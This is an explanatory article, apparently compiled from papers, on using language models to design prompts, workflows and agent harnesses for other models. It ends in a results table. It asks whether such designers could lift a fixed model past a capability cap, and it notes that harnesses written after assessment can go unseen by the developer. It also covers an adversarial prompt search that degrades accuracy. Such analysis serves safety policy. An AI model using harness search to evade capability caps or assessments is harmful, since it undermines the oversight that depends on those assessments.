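# AI systems that design prompts, workflows and agent harnesses for other models, and whether they can lift a model past a capability cap

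## Background: a fixed model, the harness around it, and a cap on capability

Automated harness design is the use of one language model to write the prompts, tools and control code that another language model works through. A language model produces text in response to text, and its abilities come from its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. The rest of the system can still change: the instructions, the documents that accompany a question, the programs the model can run, the notes it can consult, and the code that determines what happens after each reply. Researchers call this surrounding material the *harness*, or sometimes the scaffold.

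People still write most harnesses by hand. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives this work to a coding agent, a language model that can run developer tools and edit code. They think the approach became practical only around early 2026. The *target model* is the model whose performance such a system tries to raise. The *designer model*, which papers also call the optimizer, proposer, meta-agent or evolver, writes or revises the harness. The same model can fill both roles.

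### One task under four harnesses

Suppose a bookkeeper has thirty supplier invoices and wants their total in euros. The simplest harness pastes the text of all thirty under a one-line instruction and returns whatever number the model writes. The model must find the amounts, convert the currencies and add everything up in one reply, and an error on any invoice carries through to the total.

A second harness adds a tool. The model writes a short program, and the harness runs it and returns the result as text. The addition is now exact, though the model still has to copy the right amounts into the program. A third harness adds a memory, which is a file of notes from earlier months. The notes record that one supplier uses decimal commas and another mixes credit notes in with its invoices. The harness gives the model these notes before it starts. A fourth adds a checking step, a few lines of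 code that count the amounts in the sum and send the work back if there are not thirty.

That last step is a crude *verifier*, which is whatever decides whether an answer is right, such as unit tests (small automatic checks on a program), a scoring program or another model acting as judge. The bookkeeper's verifier is weak because it would accept thirty wrong amounts. The fourth harness is also a *workflow*, a programmed sequence of model calls and tool calls that answers one task. Each run leaves a *trace*, a full record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors.

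The weights are identical in all four cases, so if the total is right more often under the fourth harness than under the first, training did not cause the improvement. The bookkeeper, an engineer, or a designer model that read the traces of last month's failures could have written the note about decimal commas.

### The optimization problem and the loop

Lee and colleagues put the task of the designer into symbols. Let $M$ be the target model, $H$ a harness and $\mathcal{X}$ the distribution from which tasks $x$ come. Running $M$ inside $H$ on a task produces a trace $\tau$, which can differ from one run to the next because models choose their words partly at random. A function $r(\tau, x)$ scores the trace. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the average score as $J(M, H)$, which can be built up in two steps:

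$$J(M, H) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\big[\, s(x) \,\big], \qquad s(x) = \text{average of } r(\tau, x) \text{ over repeated runs of } M \text{ inside } H.$$

The best harness, $H^{*}$, is the one that maximizes $J(M, H)$ while $M$ stays fixed. It gives the model its highest average score over the tasks it will meet and the random variation between runs. The search changes only $H$, but the best choice depends on $M$, because a harness that suits one set of weights may suit another badly. When cost matters as well as accuracy, there may be no single best harness. In that case, Lee and colleagues keep every candidate that no other candidate beats on both counts.

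Nobody can solve this problem exactly. The possible programs are endless, and the average runs over tasks that nobody has seen yet. All the methods therefore fall back on trial and error, in a loop with the same steps:

1. The designer model looks at the record of earlier attempts and proposes a change.
2. The system runs the target model under the changed harness on a set of tasks and scores the results.
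3. A selection rule keeps the change or rejects it.
4. The next cycle starts from whatever survived.

One such cycle is an *optimization round*. A typical run in *Meta-Harness* covers about 20 rounds and 60 candidate harnesses, and the system checks that each candidate fits the required interface before scoring it. Methods differ in how much the designer may edit (a paragraph of instructions, a workflow, an entire program), how much of the record it can read, and the rule for keeping a change. None of these steps changes the target model's weights, so the loop requires only a designer and the ability to run the target model and score its answers.

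### Which tasks the designer may see

A search of this kind can appear to find an improvement when there is none. Suppose forty harnesses each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 50 tasks. Chance alone moves each measured score by about 7 percentage points in either direction. If these errors are independent, the best of the forty will on average appear to score about 65%, and a researcher who reports that score will be reporting a false gain of 15 points.

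To avoid this, researchers divide the tasks. The designer can study everything about the *development tasks*, including traces and correct answers. Scores on the *validation tasks* decide which candidates survive. The designer never sees the *held-out tasks* or receives scores on them, and the researchers run them only at the end. Kim and colleagues, for example, divide questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires a model to combine facts from several passages, into 150 for preparation, 300 for validation, 300 for a separate final choice among the candidates and 300 for the test. They have fewer questions from LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, so they use the same 50 tasks for validation and the final choice, and another 100 for the test. The splits and their names vary from paper to paper. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know whether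 the reported score comes from tasks that had no part in the search.

A comparison between harnesses can be unfair even if it uses held-out tasks. A search that tries 40 harnesses on 50 tasks each makes 2,000 attempts before it produces a result, and a plain harness given 2,000 attempts might also have done well. A comparison has a *matched budget* when every method gets the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

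### Accuracy and coverage

A system's performance can mean how often a single attempt succeeds, or how many tasks the system can solve at all, given several tries. The usual measure for both is *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts. At $k = 1$ it is ordinary accuracy, and at larger $k$ it measures coverage.

To estimate it, researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes $c$. The chance that a random selection of $k$ of those runs contains at least one success is

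$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over the tasks. When fewer than $k$ runs failed, every selection must include a success and the value is 1.

Consider four tasks, each attempted four times, first under a starting harness and then under a new one that some search has produced.

| | Starting harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, successes out of 4 | 1 | 4 |
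| Task 2, successes out of 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Task 3, successes out of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 4, successes out of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| pass@1 | 25% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 100% | 50% |

The new harness has doubled accuracy and halved coverage, so which harness is better depends on the user. The bookkeeper asks once and needs the answer to be right, so pass@1 matters most. The starting harness is better for someone who can make many attempts and has a reliable verifier to find one that works. It is also better for an attacker who needs only one success and will recognize it.

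Coverage can also overstate ability, because more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model that picks at random among four options has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@16 of 99%. A high pass@k is therefore stronger evidence of ability on tasks where a lucky guess is unlikely, such as writing a working program.

### Gains after training, and a cap on capability

A better harness is one kind of *post-training enhancement*, which is any method that improves a trained model's performance without repeating its main training. These methods include light additional training as well as changes that leave the weights alone. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares them by *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. If a model with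 a new harness matches a plain model that took five times as much compute to train, the gain is 5. The figure applies only to one kind of task and one size of model, and it is meaningless if no plain model could do the task at all.

Such gains matter to safety policy because assessments usually evaluate a model at one point in time. A *capability cap* bars the use of any model whose capability exceeds the level that current safety assessment can support. Most existing rules are less strict. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls, so a model that crosses one can still be released to customers with more safeguards. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter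 safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the relevant thresholds. Regulators have also used training compute as a proxy for capability. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and changing the harness does not change that compute.

A cap needs a *safety margin*, a gap between the model's assessed level and the cap that leaves room for later improvements. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar provision, which allowed deployment under standard safeguards when capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. It more explicitly calls for a margin that accounts for capability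 improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the assessors failed to draw out everything the model could already do. Companies that sign the code commit to proceeding only if they find the risk acceptable. This is close to a cap, but it limits risk rather than capability, so safeguards can help a model stay within it.

The required margin depends on the *deployment lifetime*, the period during which one fixed set of weights stays in use. For a model behind a company's own service, the lifetime ends when the company retires the model, but weights that anyone can download have no such end date.

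The relation between these quantities is simple to write down. Let $a$ be the assessed level, $L$ the cap, and $g(t)$ the improvement that better harnesses have brought by time $t$ after the assessment. The model stays under the cap for a lifetime $T$ only if

$$a + g(t) \le L \quad \text{for all } t \le T,$$

which means that the margin $L - a$ must cover the largest gain that arrives before retirement. Real capability is not one number, and each dangerous domain would need an inequality of its own, but the form of the problem is the same in each.

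### Two claims

The first claim is that automated design makes $g(t)$ grow without bound for as long as the model stays in use. This must mean that the model can do harder and harder tasks with the same weights, since the score on any fixed set of tasks stops at 100%. If so, no margin is large enough for an indefinite lifetime, and the only remedies are to retire models early or keep reassessing them. If the gains level off, a large enough margin could last the model's whole lifetime.

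The second claim is that a model held below the cap could write a harness that lifts that model, or another capped model, above it. If writing such a harness required a model above the cap, a cap that everyone observed would also keep those designers out of use. But if a capped model is good enough to write one, every customer with access to a capped model also has access to a designer.

Both claims matter to anyone who assesses a model once and then lets people use it for years. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example safety argument that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". In the notation above, that is a statement about $J(M, H)$ for every harness $H$, including ones nobody has written yet, but an assessor can test only a handful.

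Some policies have tried to address this by repeating the assessment. According to the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company's original policy called for new evaluations every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and a later revision called for them after six months of accumulated enhancements. The European Commission's code calls for companies to update their safety report when a model gains tools, gets more computation per answer or is used in new kinds of product. Such rules work best when improvements come slowly and the developer knows about them, but a developer may never see a harness that a customer's designer model wrote overnight.

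Either of the two claims can also be true without the other. A capped model might manage a single limited improvement, which would be enough to cross the cap if the model were already close to it. Or the gains might continue indefinitely but require ever stronger designers, in which case the cap would limit them.

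## How a model improves another model's prompts

Prompt text is the easiest part of a harness to delegate to a designer model, and researchers have been delegating it since at least 2022. Their methods differ mainly in what they give the designer as input. The earliest supplied a few solved examples, and recent ones supply full traces with written feedback.

### Examples, scores and programs with several calls

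*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). The designer model is given some inputs with their correct outputs and writes many instructions that could have produced those outputs. The system scores each instruction and keeps the best. These instructions did about as well as or better than human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one test set and on 17 of 21 tasks from another.

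In APE's basic form, the designer isn't shown how its proposals scored. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) describes OPRO, a method in which the designer receives earlier prompts with their scores, a description of the task and a few examples, then writes new prompts meant to score higher. The designer has to infer from the earlier prompts and scores what made some prompts better. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) examines the limits of small models in that role.

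Scores are harder to use when a program makes several model calls. Each call has its own prompt, and a wrong final answer doesn't show which prompt was at fault. *DSPy* (2023) describes a framework in which a developer writes the sequence of calls and a metric, and an optimizer fills in the prompts. The optimizer runs the program on training tasks and keeps the traces that pass the metric. It then turns each call's input and output into a worked example for that call's prompt, so nobody has to write examples for the intermediate steps.

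*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches over instructions and examples together. The heaviest setting of its successor, MIPROv2, proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each call has that many options, a program with two calls has (18 × 18)<sup>2</sup>, or about 105,000, combinations. MIPRO therefore tests only some of the combinations and fits a statistical model to their scores to predict the rest. It then tries the promising ones and updates its predictions. MIPRO beat the baselines on five of seven programs, by as much as 13% in accuracy.

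### Criticism passed backwards

*TextGrad* (2024) deals with the question of fault in another way. It copies the structure of backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks by passing error signals from the output back towards the input, but the signals are written comments. If a step produces $v$ from $u$, a language model reads both, together with the comments already collected on $v$, and writes a comment on $u$:

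$$\text{comments}(u) \leftarrow \text{comments}(u) \cup \{\text{LLM}(u,\, v,\, \text{comments}(v))\}.$$

In the invoice example, the comment on the total might be that it is 900 euros too high. The comment on the list of amounts would be that it counts a credit note as a charge, and the comment on the prompt would be that it never mentions credit notes. A model then uses these comments to revise the prompt. The method depends on each comment being right, since an error in the comment on the total would carry over into the comments on the list and the prompt.

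### GEPA step by step

*GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the designer the trace itself. It also provides the text that a verifier produces while computing a score, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.

GEPA divides the training tasks into a feedback set, which the designer may read, and a validation set. It runs the starting prompts on every validation task and then repeats the following round:

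1. Choose one earlier candidate as the parent. A candidate is a full set of prompts for the program.
2. Choose one model call whose prompt will change, taking the calls in turn.
3. Run the parent on three tasks from the feedback set and record the traces, scores and written feedback.
4. Show the designer the current prompt and these records, and ask for a better prompt.
5. Run the new candidate on the same three tasks. If the average score has not improved, discard it.
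6. Otherwise, run it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget of runs is used up, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The choice of parent is where the "Pareto" in the name comes in. A candidate leads a validation task if no other candidate scores higher on it. GEPA first drops every candidate that some other candidate matches on all tasks and beats on at least one. If $f_k$ is the number of tasks that candidate $k$ leads, GEPA picks it as the parent with probability

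$$P(k) = \frac{f_k}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1 to 3 and prompt B solves only task 4. A method that always revises the prompt with the best average would never return to B. GEPA picks B a quarter of the time, so later prompts can still use whatever B got right about task 4. On four benchmarks, this rule gained 12.4 percentage points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt and 5.1 for keeping the top four.

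GEPA uses six runs to test each proposed prompt, three before the revision and three after. If it accepts the proposal, it also runs the new prompt once on every validation task. In one benchmark, with 111 validation tasks and a budget of 2,426 runs, GEPA can accept fewer than twenty prompts.

### Two rounds on one task

That benchmark, PUPA, tests privacy. A trusted model rewrites a user's question before a more powerful outside model sees it. A useful answer raises the score, and leaked personal details lower it. Agrawal and colleagues published successive prompts from one GEPA run on this task. The prompts and validation scores below come from that run, but the user questions, diagnoses and three-task scores are made up to show the steps in between.

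In round 1, the starting prompt is two sentences long. It asks for a privacy-preserving request to an outside model and scores 82.3 on the validation set. In one of three tasks, a tenant asks for help with a letter to her landlord. The trace shows that the target model removed her street address but passed on her name and city. The verifier gives full marks for the quality of the answer and low marks for privacy, and the average over the three tasks is 0.70. The designer concludes that the prompt asks for privacy without specifying which details are private or what should replace them. It writes a new prompt of about a page, which tells the model to generalize or leave out names, places, dates and web links, and to keep the purpose of the question. The average on the same three tasks rises to 0.90, so GEPA runs the new prompt on the validation set, where it scores 91.0.

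In round 2, GEPA picks the new prompt as the parent and draws three other tasks. In one, a student wants an essay plan for a course listed under her university's internal code. The outgoing request omits her name but includes the code, which could identify the university. The designer notes that the prompt covers names and places but not such codes. The published revision adds institutions and course codes to the list and suggests replacing one such code with "an interdisciplinary health minor". The three-task average rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and the validation score is 94.4. GEPA would have discarded the revision if the average had stayed at 0.80.

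The next prompt on the published path gained only 0.2 points, but a later revision produced the best prompt of the run. The target model could follow all of these rules from the start, but the initial prompt did not include them.

### Gains, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with two target models, the small open model Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Besides PUPA and HotpotQA, the benchmarks cover contest mathematics (AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math), following exact instructions about the form of an answer (IFBench) and checking claims against several Wikipedia articles (HoVer). The researchers also trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

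| Average over six benchmarks | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| Gain from MIPROv2 | +2.6 | +5.6 |
| Gain from TextGrad | not tested | +6.1 |
| Gain from GRPO | +3.7 | not tested |
| Gain from GEPA | +9.6 | +12.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. On IFBench, GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs, while GRPO used about 35 times as many. The six GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 mini cost 86 US dollars in total. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, 38% to 32%, but that test has only 30 questions, each repeated five times, so the gap is about two questions.

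These results show that prompt search can take far fewer runs than retraining, but GEPA and GRPO did not have matched budgets. GRPO learned only from scores, while GEPA's designer could read feedback such as which documents a HotpotQA search still had to find. Reinforcement learning may also need more than 24,000 runs, since other researchers have used hundreds of thousands. The comparison with TextGrad is fairer because TextGrad had the same limit on runs as GEPA and nearly the same feedback. GEPA gained twice as much as TextGrad.

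Prompts that GEPA developed entirely with the weaker Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9.0 points when reused unchanged. This result bears on whether a capped model could improve another model.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested how much of the gain comes from reading traces. He used APE's method, in which the designer sees random examples, proposes prompts and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 mini, this matched GEPA's average over the same six benchmarks with 55% fewer runs. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, but the simpler method did better on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. On HoVer it needed as many runs as GEPA, after a smaller search had done poorly. Chen also did the experiment only once. Even so, much of prompt optimizers' gain seems to come from making several proposals and measuring them, and the traces matter most when a task takes several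 steps of reasoning.

### Adding to a playbook

Each GEPA revision replaces the prompt with new text, so a later revision can lose an earlier lesson. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, instead adds material to a playbook. In three separate steps, ACE attempts a task, reflects on the attempt and decides which lessons to keep. The harness then inserts the playbook into the prompt. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) object in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* that the fixed template around the playbook limits what the designer can revise.

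One comparison of the methods used GPT-4.1 as the target and GPT-5 as the designer. ACE averaged 71.2 across three benchmarks and GEPA averaged 61.5. However, ACE's starting prompts already scored 7.0 points higher than GEPA's, so ACE gained 11.0 points and GEPA 8.3. ACE did far better on a benchmark of specialist calculations, and GEPA gained more on HotpotQA.

Other designers keep notes for themselves. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent records in a file which wordings helped or hurt and which changes have already failed. Validation accuracy still fell by 3 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, when the agent added three refinements at once after encouraging training scores. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets the designer revise its method for building the playbook. It reports higher accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer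 runs, but that accuracy is on the training tasks.

### What the designer should read

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, kept the search method fixed, using one similar to GEPA, and compared nine strategies for giving the designer evidence. Qwen3.5-9B was both target and designer. In each of 20 rounds, the target answered 20 training tasks and the designer wrote five revisions of the prompt, usually reading three of the answers before each one. The strategies included showing only failures, showing a balanced mix of failures and successes, showing no examples, and letting a model judge the revisions. Each strategy ran once on each of five benchmarks.

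Showing only failures gave the largest average gain on held-out tasks, 8.0 points, followed by the balanced mix with 7.5. Most of the failures-only gain came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. Without that benchmark, its average gain is 1.5 points, and the largest is 3.3, from a strategy that alternates between showing examples and showing none. No strategy was best in every case, and small differences between them mean little because each combination was searched only once.

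The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are more informative about the limits of prompts. The eight strategies that changed the prompt all raised the validation score, by 4 to 7 points, but lowered the average on held-out questions, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Some of these losses are small enough to be noise, but none of the gains carried over. The designer had found wordings that happened to suit the validation questions.

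The study also shows that frequent small gains on the validation set can be misleading. When the designer had no examples to read, it often wrote a prompt that beat its parent on that set, but the final prompts gained only 1.4 points on held-out tasks. Testing each new prompt on a few examples before validation raised the gain to 4.5 points.

*p1* (2026) offers a reason why the benchmark matters so much. When prompts help on some tasks and hurt on others, their average scores over a varied set end up close together, and the search has more trouble telling a better prompt from one that scored well by chance. When tasks are alike, as in IFBench, a prompt that helps on one tends to help on the rest, so adding more tasks does not shrink the differences between prompts. More searching does not reliably improve the result. In *APO-DD* (2026), which applies prompt optimization to sorting mixed-up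 chat messages into separate conversations, the held-out score went up and down over 100,000 model calls.

### Which edits help and which do harm

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) examines individual prompt edits. Its main data are 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from DSPy runs with MIPROv2, with another 17,708 pairs from TextGrad and GEPA as a rougher check. The runs cover five target models and eleven benchmarks. GPT-4o rated the prompts on features such as clarity and redundant information, and a separate program searched the inserted text for certain kinds of phrases.

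For each feature they compared edits that increased it ($T_i = 1$) with edits that did not ($T_i = 0$). If $Y_i$ is the change in accuracy after edit $i$, the estimate is the difference between two weighted averages:

$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0, \qquad \text{where } \bar{Y}_t = \sum_{i:\,T_i = t} w_i\, Y_i \Big/ \sum_{i:\,T_i = t} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is larger when the edit was unlikely given the earlier prompt. This makes the two groups more comparable, because optimizers make different edits to short prompts than to long ones. Four associations out of 75 tests survived a correction for the number of tests:

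| Edit | Kind of task | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant text | Step-by-step manipulation of letters and lists | −6.0 points |
| More instructions to monitor one's own reasoning | Step-by-step manipulation of letters and lists | +6.2 points |
| Inserting phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Arithmetic word problems | −10.3 points |
| Inserting demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

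These results don't prove that the edits caused the changes. Optimizers often add warnings when a prompt is already failing, and they usually change several things at once. The result for arithmetic comes mostly from one benchmark. The result for redundant text is also doubtful, because longer prompts were associated with higher accuracy on the same tasks. The evidence that self-monitoring helps is stronger, because a simple count of words about reasoning shows the same pattern, including in the TextGrad and GEPA data.

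A prompt's wording can harm a model's performance. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that would lower GPT-5 mini's score on AIME-2025 without removing or contradicting any of the instructions. The prompt it found surrounded the answer-format instruction with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "&lt;final answer&gt;" instead of filling it in. How a model reads its instructions can therefore change its score a lot, even when its mathematical ability stays the same.

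### What a prompt cannot change

All these searches leave most of the harness alone. If $\pi$ stands for the prompts and $C$ for the tools and control code, then a prompt optimizer looks for the best $\pi$ with $C$ fixed, and

$$\max_{\pi} J\big(M, (\pi, C)\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi',\, C'} J\big(M, (\pi', C')\big).$$

The bookkeeper's model may not follow an instruction in its prompt to count the invoices, and the prompt cannot make the harness run the count and send the work back. Rewording the prompt also cannot add a tool for running programs if the harness lacks one.

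Two experiments on HotpotQA show how much the gain from a better prompt depends on the parts of the harness that stay fixed. In GEPA's version, one of the prompts tells the model how to write a second search query. Improving that prompt retrieves better documents, and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. Zhou and Cheng's harness retrieved three paragraphs in advance and never searched again. If those paragraphs lacked the necessary fact, no prompt could retrieve it, and six of their nine strategies ended with the prompt they had started from. The two experiments used different models, so the harness may not explain all of the difference in results.

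A better prompt can still improve a model's results considerably. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a recently introduced AMD chip, with up to ten attempts per program and error messages after each attempt. Its programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. GEPA used passages from technical manuals to write a single prompt that raised this to 26.85%, although the prompt was tested on the same tasks used to develop it. The prompt gave GPT-4o knowledge that it had lacked or failed to use. People had written the loop that provided the repeated attempts and error messages, and GEPA could not change it.

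*DSPy* already allowed for a further optimization stage that changes a program's control flow. A designer that can change control flow can add a search, a check or another attempt wherever the traces show one is missing.

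## How a model searches for new workflows and agent designs

A designer model has to write code to change control flow. The code can contain loops, votes among several answers, and calls in which the model reviews its own work.

Some earlier methods described a workflow as a graph, with points for model calls and arrows for the text that passes between them. Loops and conditions are awkward to express in a graph but are built into ordinary code, and a general programming language can in principle express any harness. However, a badly written program may break and produce nothing, whereas a badly worded prompt still produces an answer.

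### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, introduced one of the first methods that searches over complete designs in code. They call it Meta Agent Search, and their "meta agent" is the designer model. It receives a framework of fewer than 100 lines that handles routine work, such as sending a prompt to the target model. The designer then has to write only one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. Hu and colleagues call each such program an agent. A search runs as follows:

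1. The researchers fill an archive with known designs and their scores. One tells the model to reason before answering, another has it criticize and revise its answer, and a third has several copies of the model debate.
2. The designer reads the whole archive and proposes an "interestingly new" agent. It explains the idea, names it and writes the code.
3. The designer reviews its proposal twice. In the first pass, it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't new enough, and looks for mistakes. In the second, it checks the code again against a list of common errors.
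4. The system runs the agent on validation tasks. If the code fails, the designer reads the error message and repairs it, up to five times.
5. The system adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the designer starts on the next one.

GEPA discards a revision that doesn't raise the score, but Meta Agent Search keeps weak designs because later designs may reuse parts of them. Hu and colleagues saw this happen on ARC, a set of puzzles where the solver must infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Varied feedback appeared in round 5, reviews by simulated experts in round 11 and imitation human feedback in round 12. None of these ideas scored well at first, but the best agent combined all three.

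That agent writes five candidate programs for a puzzle and drops any that fail on every example. It collects comments on the rest, revises each one three times and passes the best three to a final call. One line of its code, meant to remove repetition from the comments, instead splits them into words, deletes the duplicates and joins the remaining words in arbitrary order, so the model revises its programs from scrambled text. The agent still ranked first because the search measures only the final score, not whether each part works.

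### Gains and transfer in 2024

In these experiments, GPT-4o designed agents for the weaker GPT-3.5. On small ARC puzzles, the best agent solved 13.7% of 60 held-out questions, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made design. Hu and colleagues also ran separate 30-round searches on four other benchmarks: DROP (reading comprehension, scored by how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer), MGSM (multilingual school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GPQA.

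| Held-out score, GPT-3.5 as target | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made design | 65.8 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 31.6 |
| Prompt search with OPRO | 69.1 | 30.6 | 67.6 | 32.9 |
| Meta Agent Search | 79.4 | 53.4 | 69.6 | 34.6 |
| Meta Agent Search, empty archive | 73.9 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 32.7 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are large. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are 3.7 and 3.0 points and may be partly noise, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had enough knowledge for the reading and mathematics questions but lost marks through careless errors, which a better workflow can catch. It often lacked the knowledge for the science questions, which more checking can't supply.

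The search that started with an empty archive did better on MGSM than the one that started with hand-made designs. Hu and colleagues think the known designs may have narrowed the search. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since later experiments found that results varied widely between repeated searches.

Some of the designs also worked on tasks outside the search. Hu and colleagues tested the three best agents for MGSM on other benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English, the best of the three scored 69.5%, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-made design. All three also beat the hand-made designs on DROP. On MMLU, one of the three scored below every hand-made design, and on GPQA none of them beat the best hand-made design.

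Transfer to other models was similarly uneven. The researchers ran the three best ARC agents from the GPT-3.5 search on stronger models. One reached 37.0% accuracy with GPT-4o, compared with 23.0% for the best hand-made design, and 48.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 39.3%. The other two scored within about a point of the best hand-made design on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent that had scored highest on GPT-3.5 scored lowest of the three on both stronger models. Hu and colleagues think GPT-3.5 judges answers poorly and needs an elaborate feedback process, while stronger models benefit more from simple feedback and repeated revision.

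A search that tests its designs only on a weak model can still find one that improves a stronger model. GPT-4o was the designer throughout, so this doesn't show that a weak model could have written the design.

### AFlow: a tree of workflows

Meta Agent Search puts every earlier agent into the designer's prompt, so the prompt grows with each round. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead arranges workflows in a tree. Each new workflow is a small change to an earlier one, and the designer receives only that earlier workflow's record.

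A workflow in AFlow consists of nodes and the code that connects them. Each node is one call to a language model, with a prompt, an output format and a setting for randomness. AFlow fixes the model, the format and the randomness, and searches over the prompts and the connecting code. It also supplies ready-made combinations of nodes, called operators, for common jobs such as voting among answers, running a program or reviewing and revising a draft.

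The search starts from a blank template, a single call without a special prompt. AFlow runs it five times on a fifth of the tasks and keeps those whose scores vary most from run to run. These become the validation set, and the other four fifths are for the final test. Each round then has four steps:

1. **Selection.** AFlow picks a parent from the best workflows so far and the blank template.
2. **Expansion.** The designer reads the parent, a list of earlier changes to it with their results, and logs of its answers. It then makes one change.
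3. **Scoring.** The new workflow runs five times on the validation set, and AFlow averages the scores.
4. **Recording.** AFlow stores the change and its result with the parent, so that the designer can see what has already failed there.

If workflow $i$ has score $s_i$, and $n$ workflows are available as parents, AFlow picks $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}.$$

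The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, and the second favours high scores. The paper's main text sets $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $\alpha$ to 0.4, though its appendix swaps the two values. In a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, the three best workflows scored 55.1, 53.8 and 53.1, and the blank template scored 48.7. With the main text's values and scores out of 100, AFlow would pick these four candidates with probabilities of about 43%, 27%, 22% and 8%. The blank template can therefore still start a new branch late in the search.

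In that run, adding an operator that writes and runs Python code raised the score from 48.7 to 52.4. Adding a vote among several solutions raised it to 52.8, and adding a call that writes out a detailed solution raised it to 55.1 by round 5. Another branch used a vote without the Python operator and fell to 43.4. The designer also proposed adding a vote to the same parent three times, in nearly the same words, and the results were 52.8, 47.2 and 52.4. Whether an idea appears to work can therefore depend on how the designer writes it and on chance in the scoring.

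### What a discovered workflow looks like

AFlow found its best workflow for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in round 14. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
def solve(problem):
    candidates = [write_program(problem) for i in range(3)]
    best = choose_one(candidates)
    passed, best = run_test_and_revise(best, tries=3)
    if passed:
        return best
    return fix_program(problem, best)
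```

The model writes three programs and then chooses one. The harness tests the chosen program, and if it fails, the model can revise it up to three times. If it still fails, the model makes one last correction, which the workflow returns untested. A prompt optimizer could improve the instructions inside `write_program` or `fix_program`, but it could not add the test or the two extra drafts.

Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer, with 20 rounds per search. With GPT-4o mini as the target, the held-out results were:

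| | HotpotQA | DROP | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 68.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 71.8 | 92.7 | 48.6 | 72.8 |
| Vote among five answers | 68.9 | 78.8 | 91.6 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 50.4 | 76.0 |
| Meta Agent Search | 64.5 | 76.6 | 82.4 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 35.4 | 67.2 |
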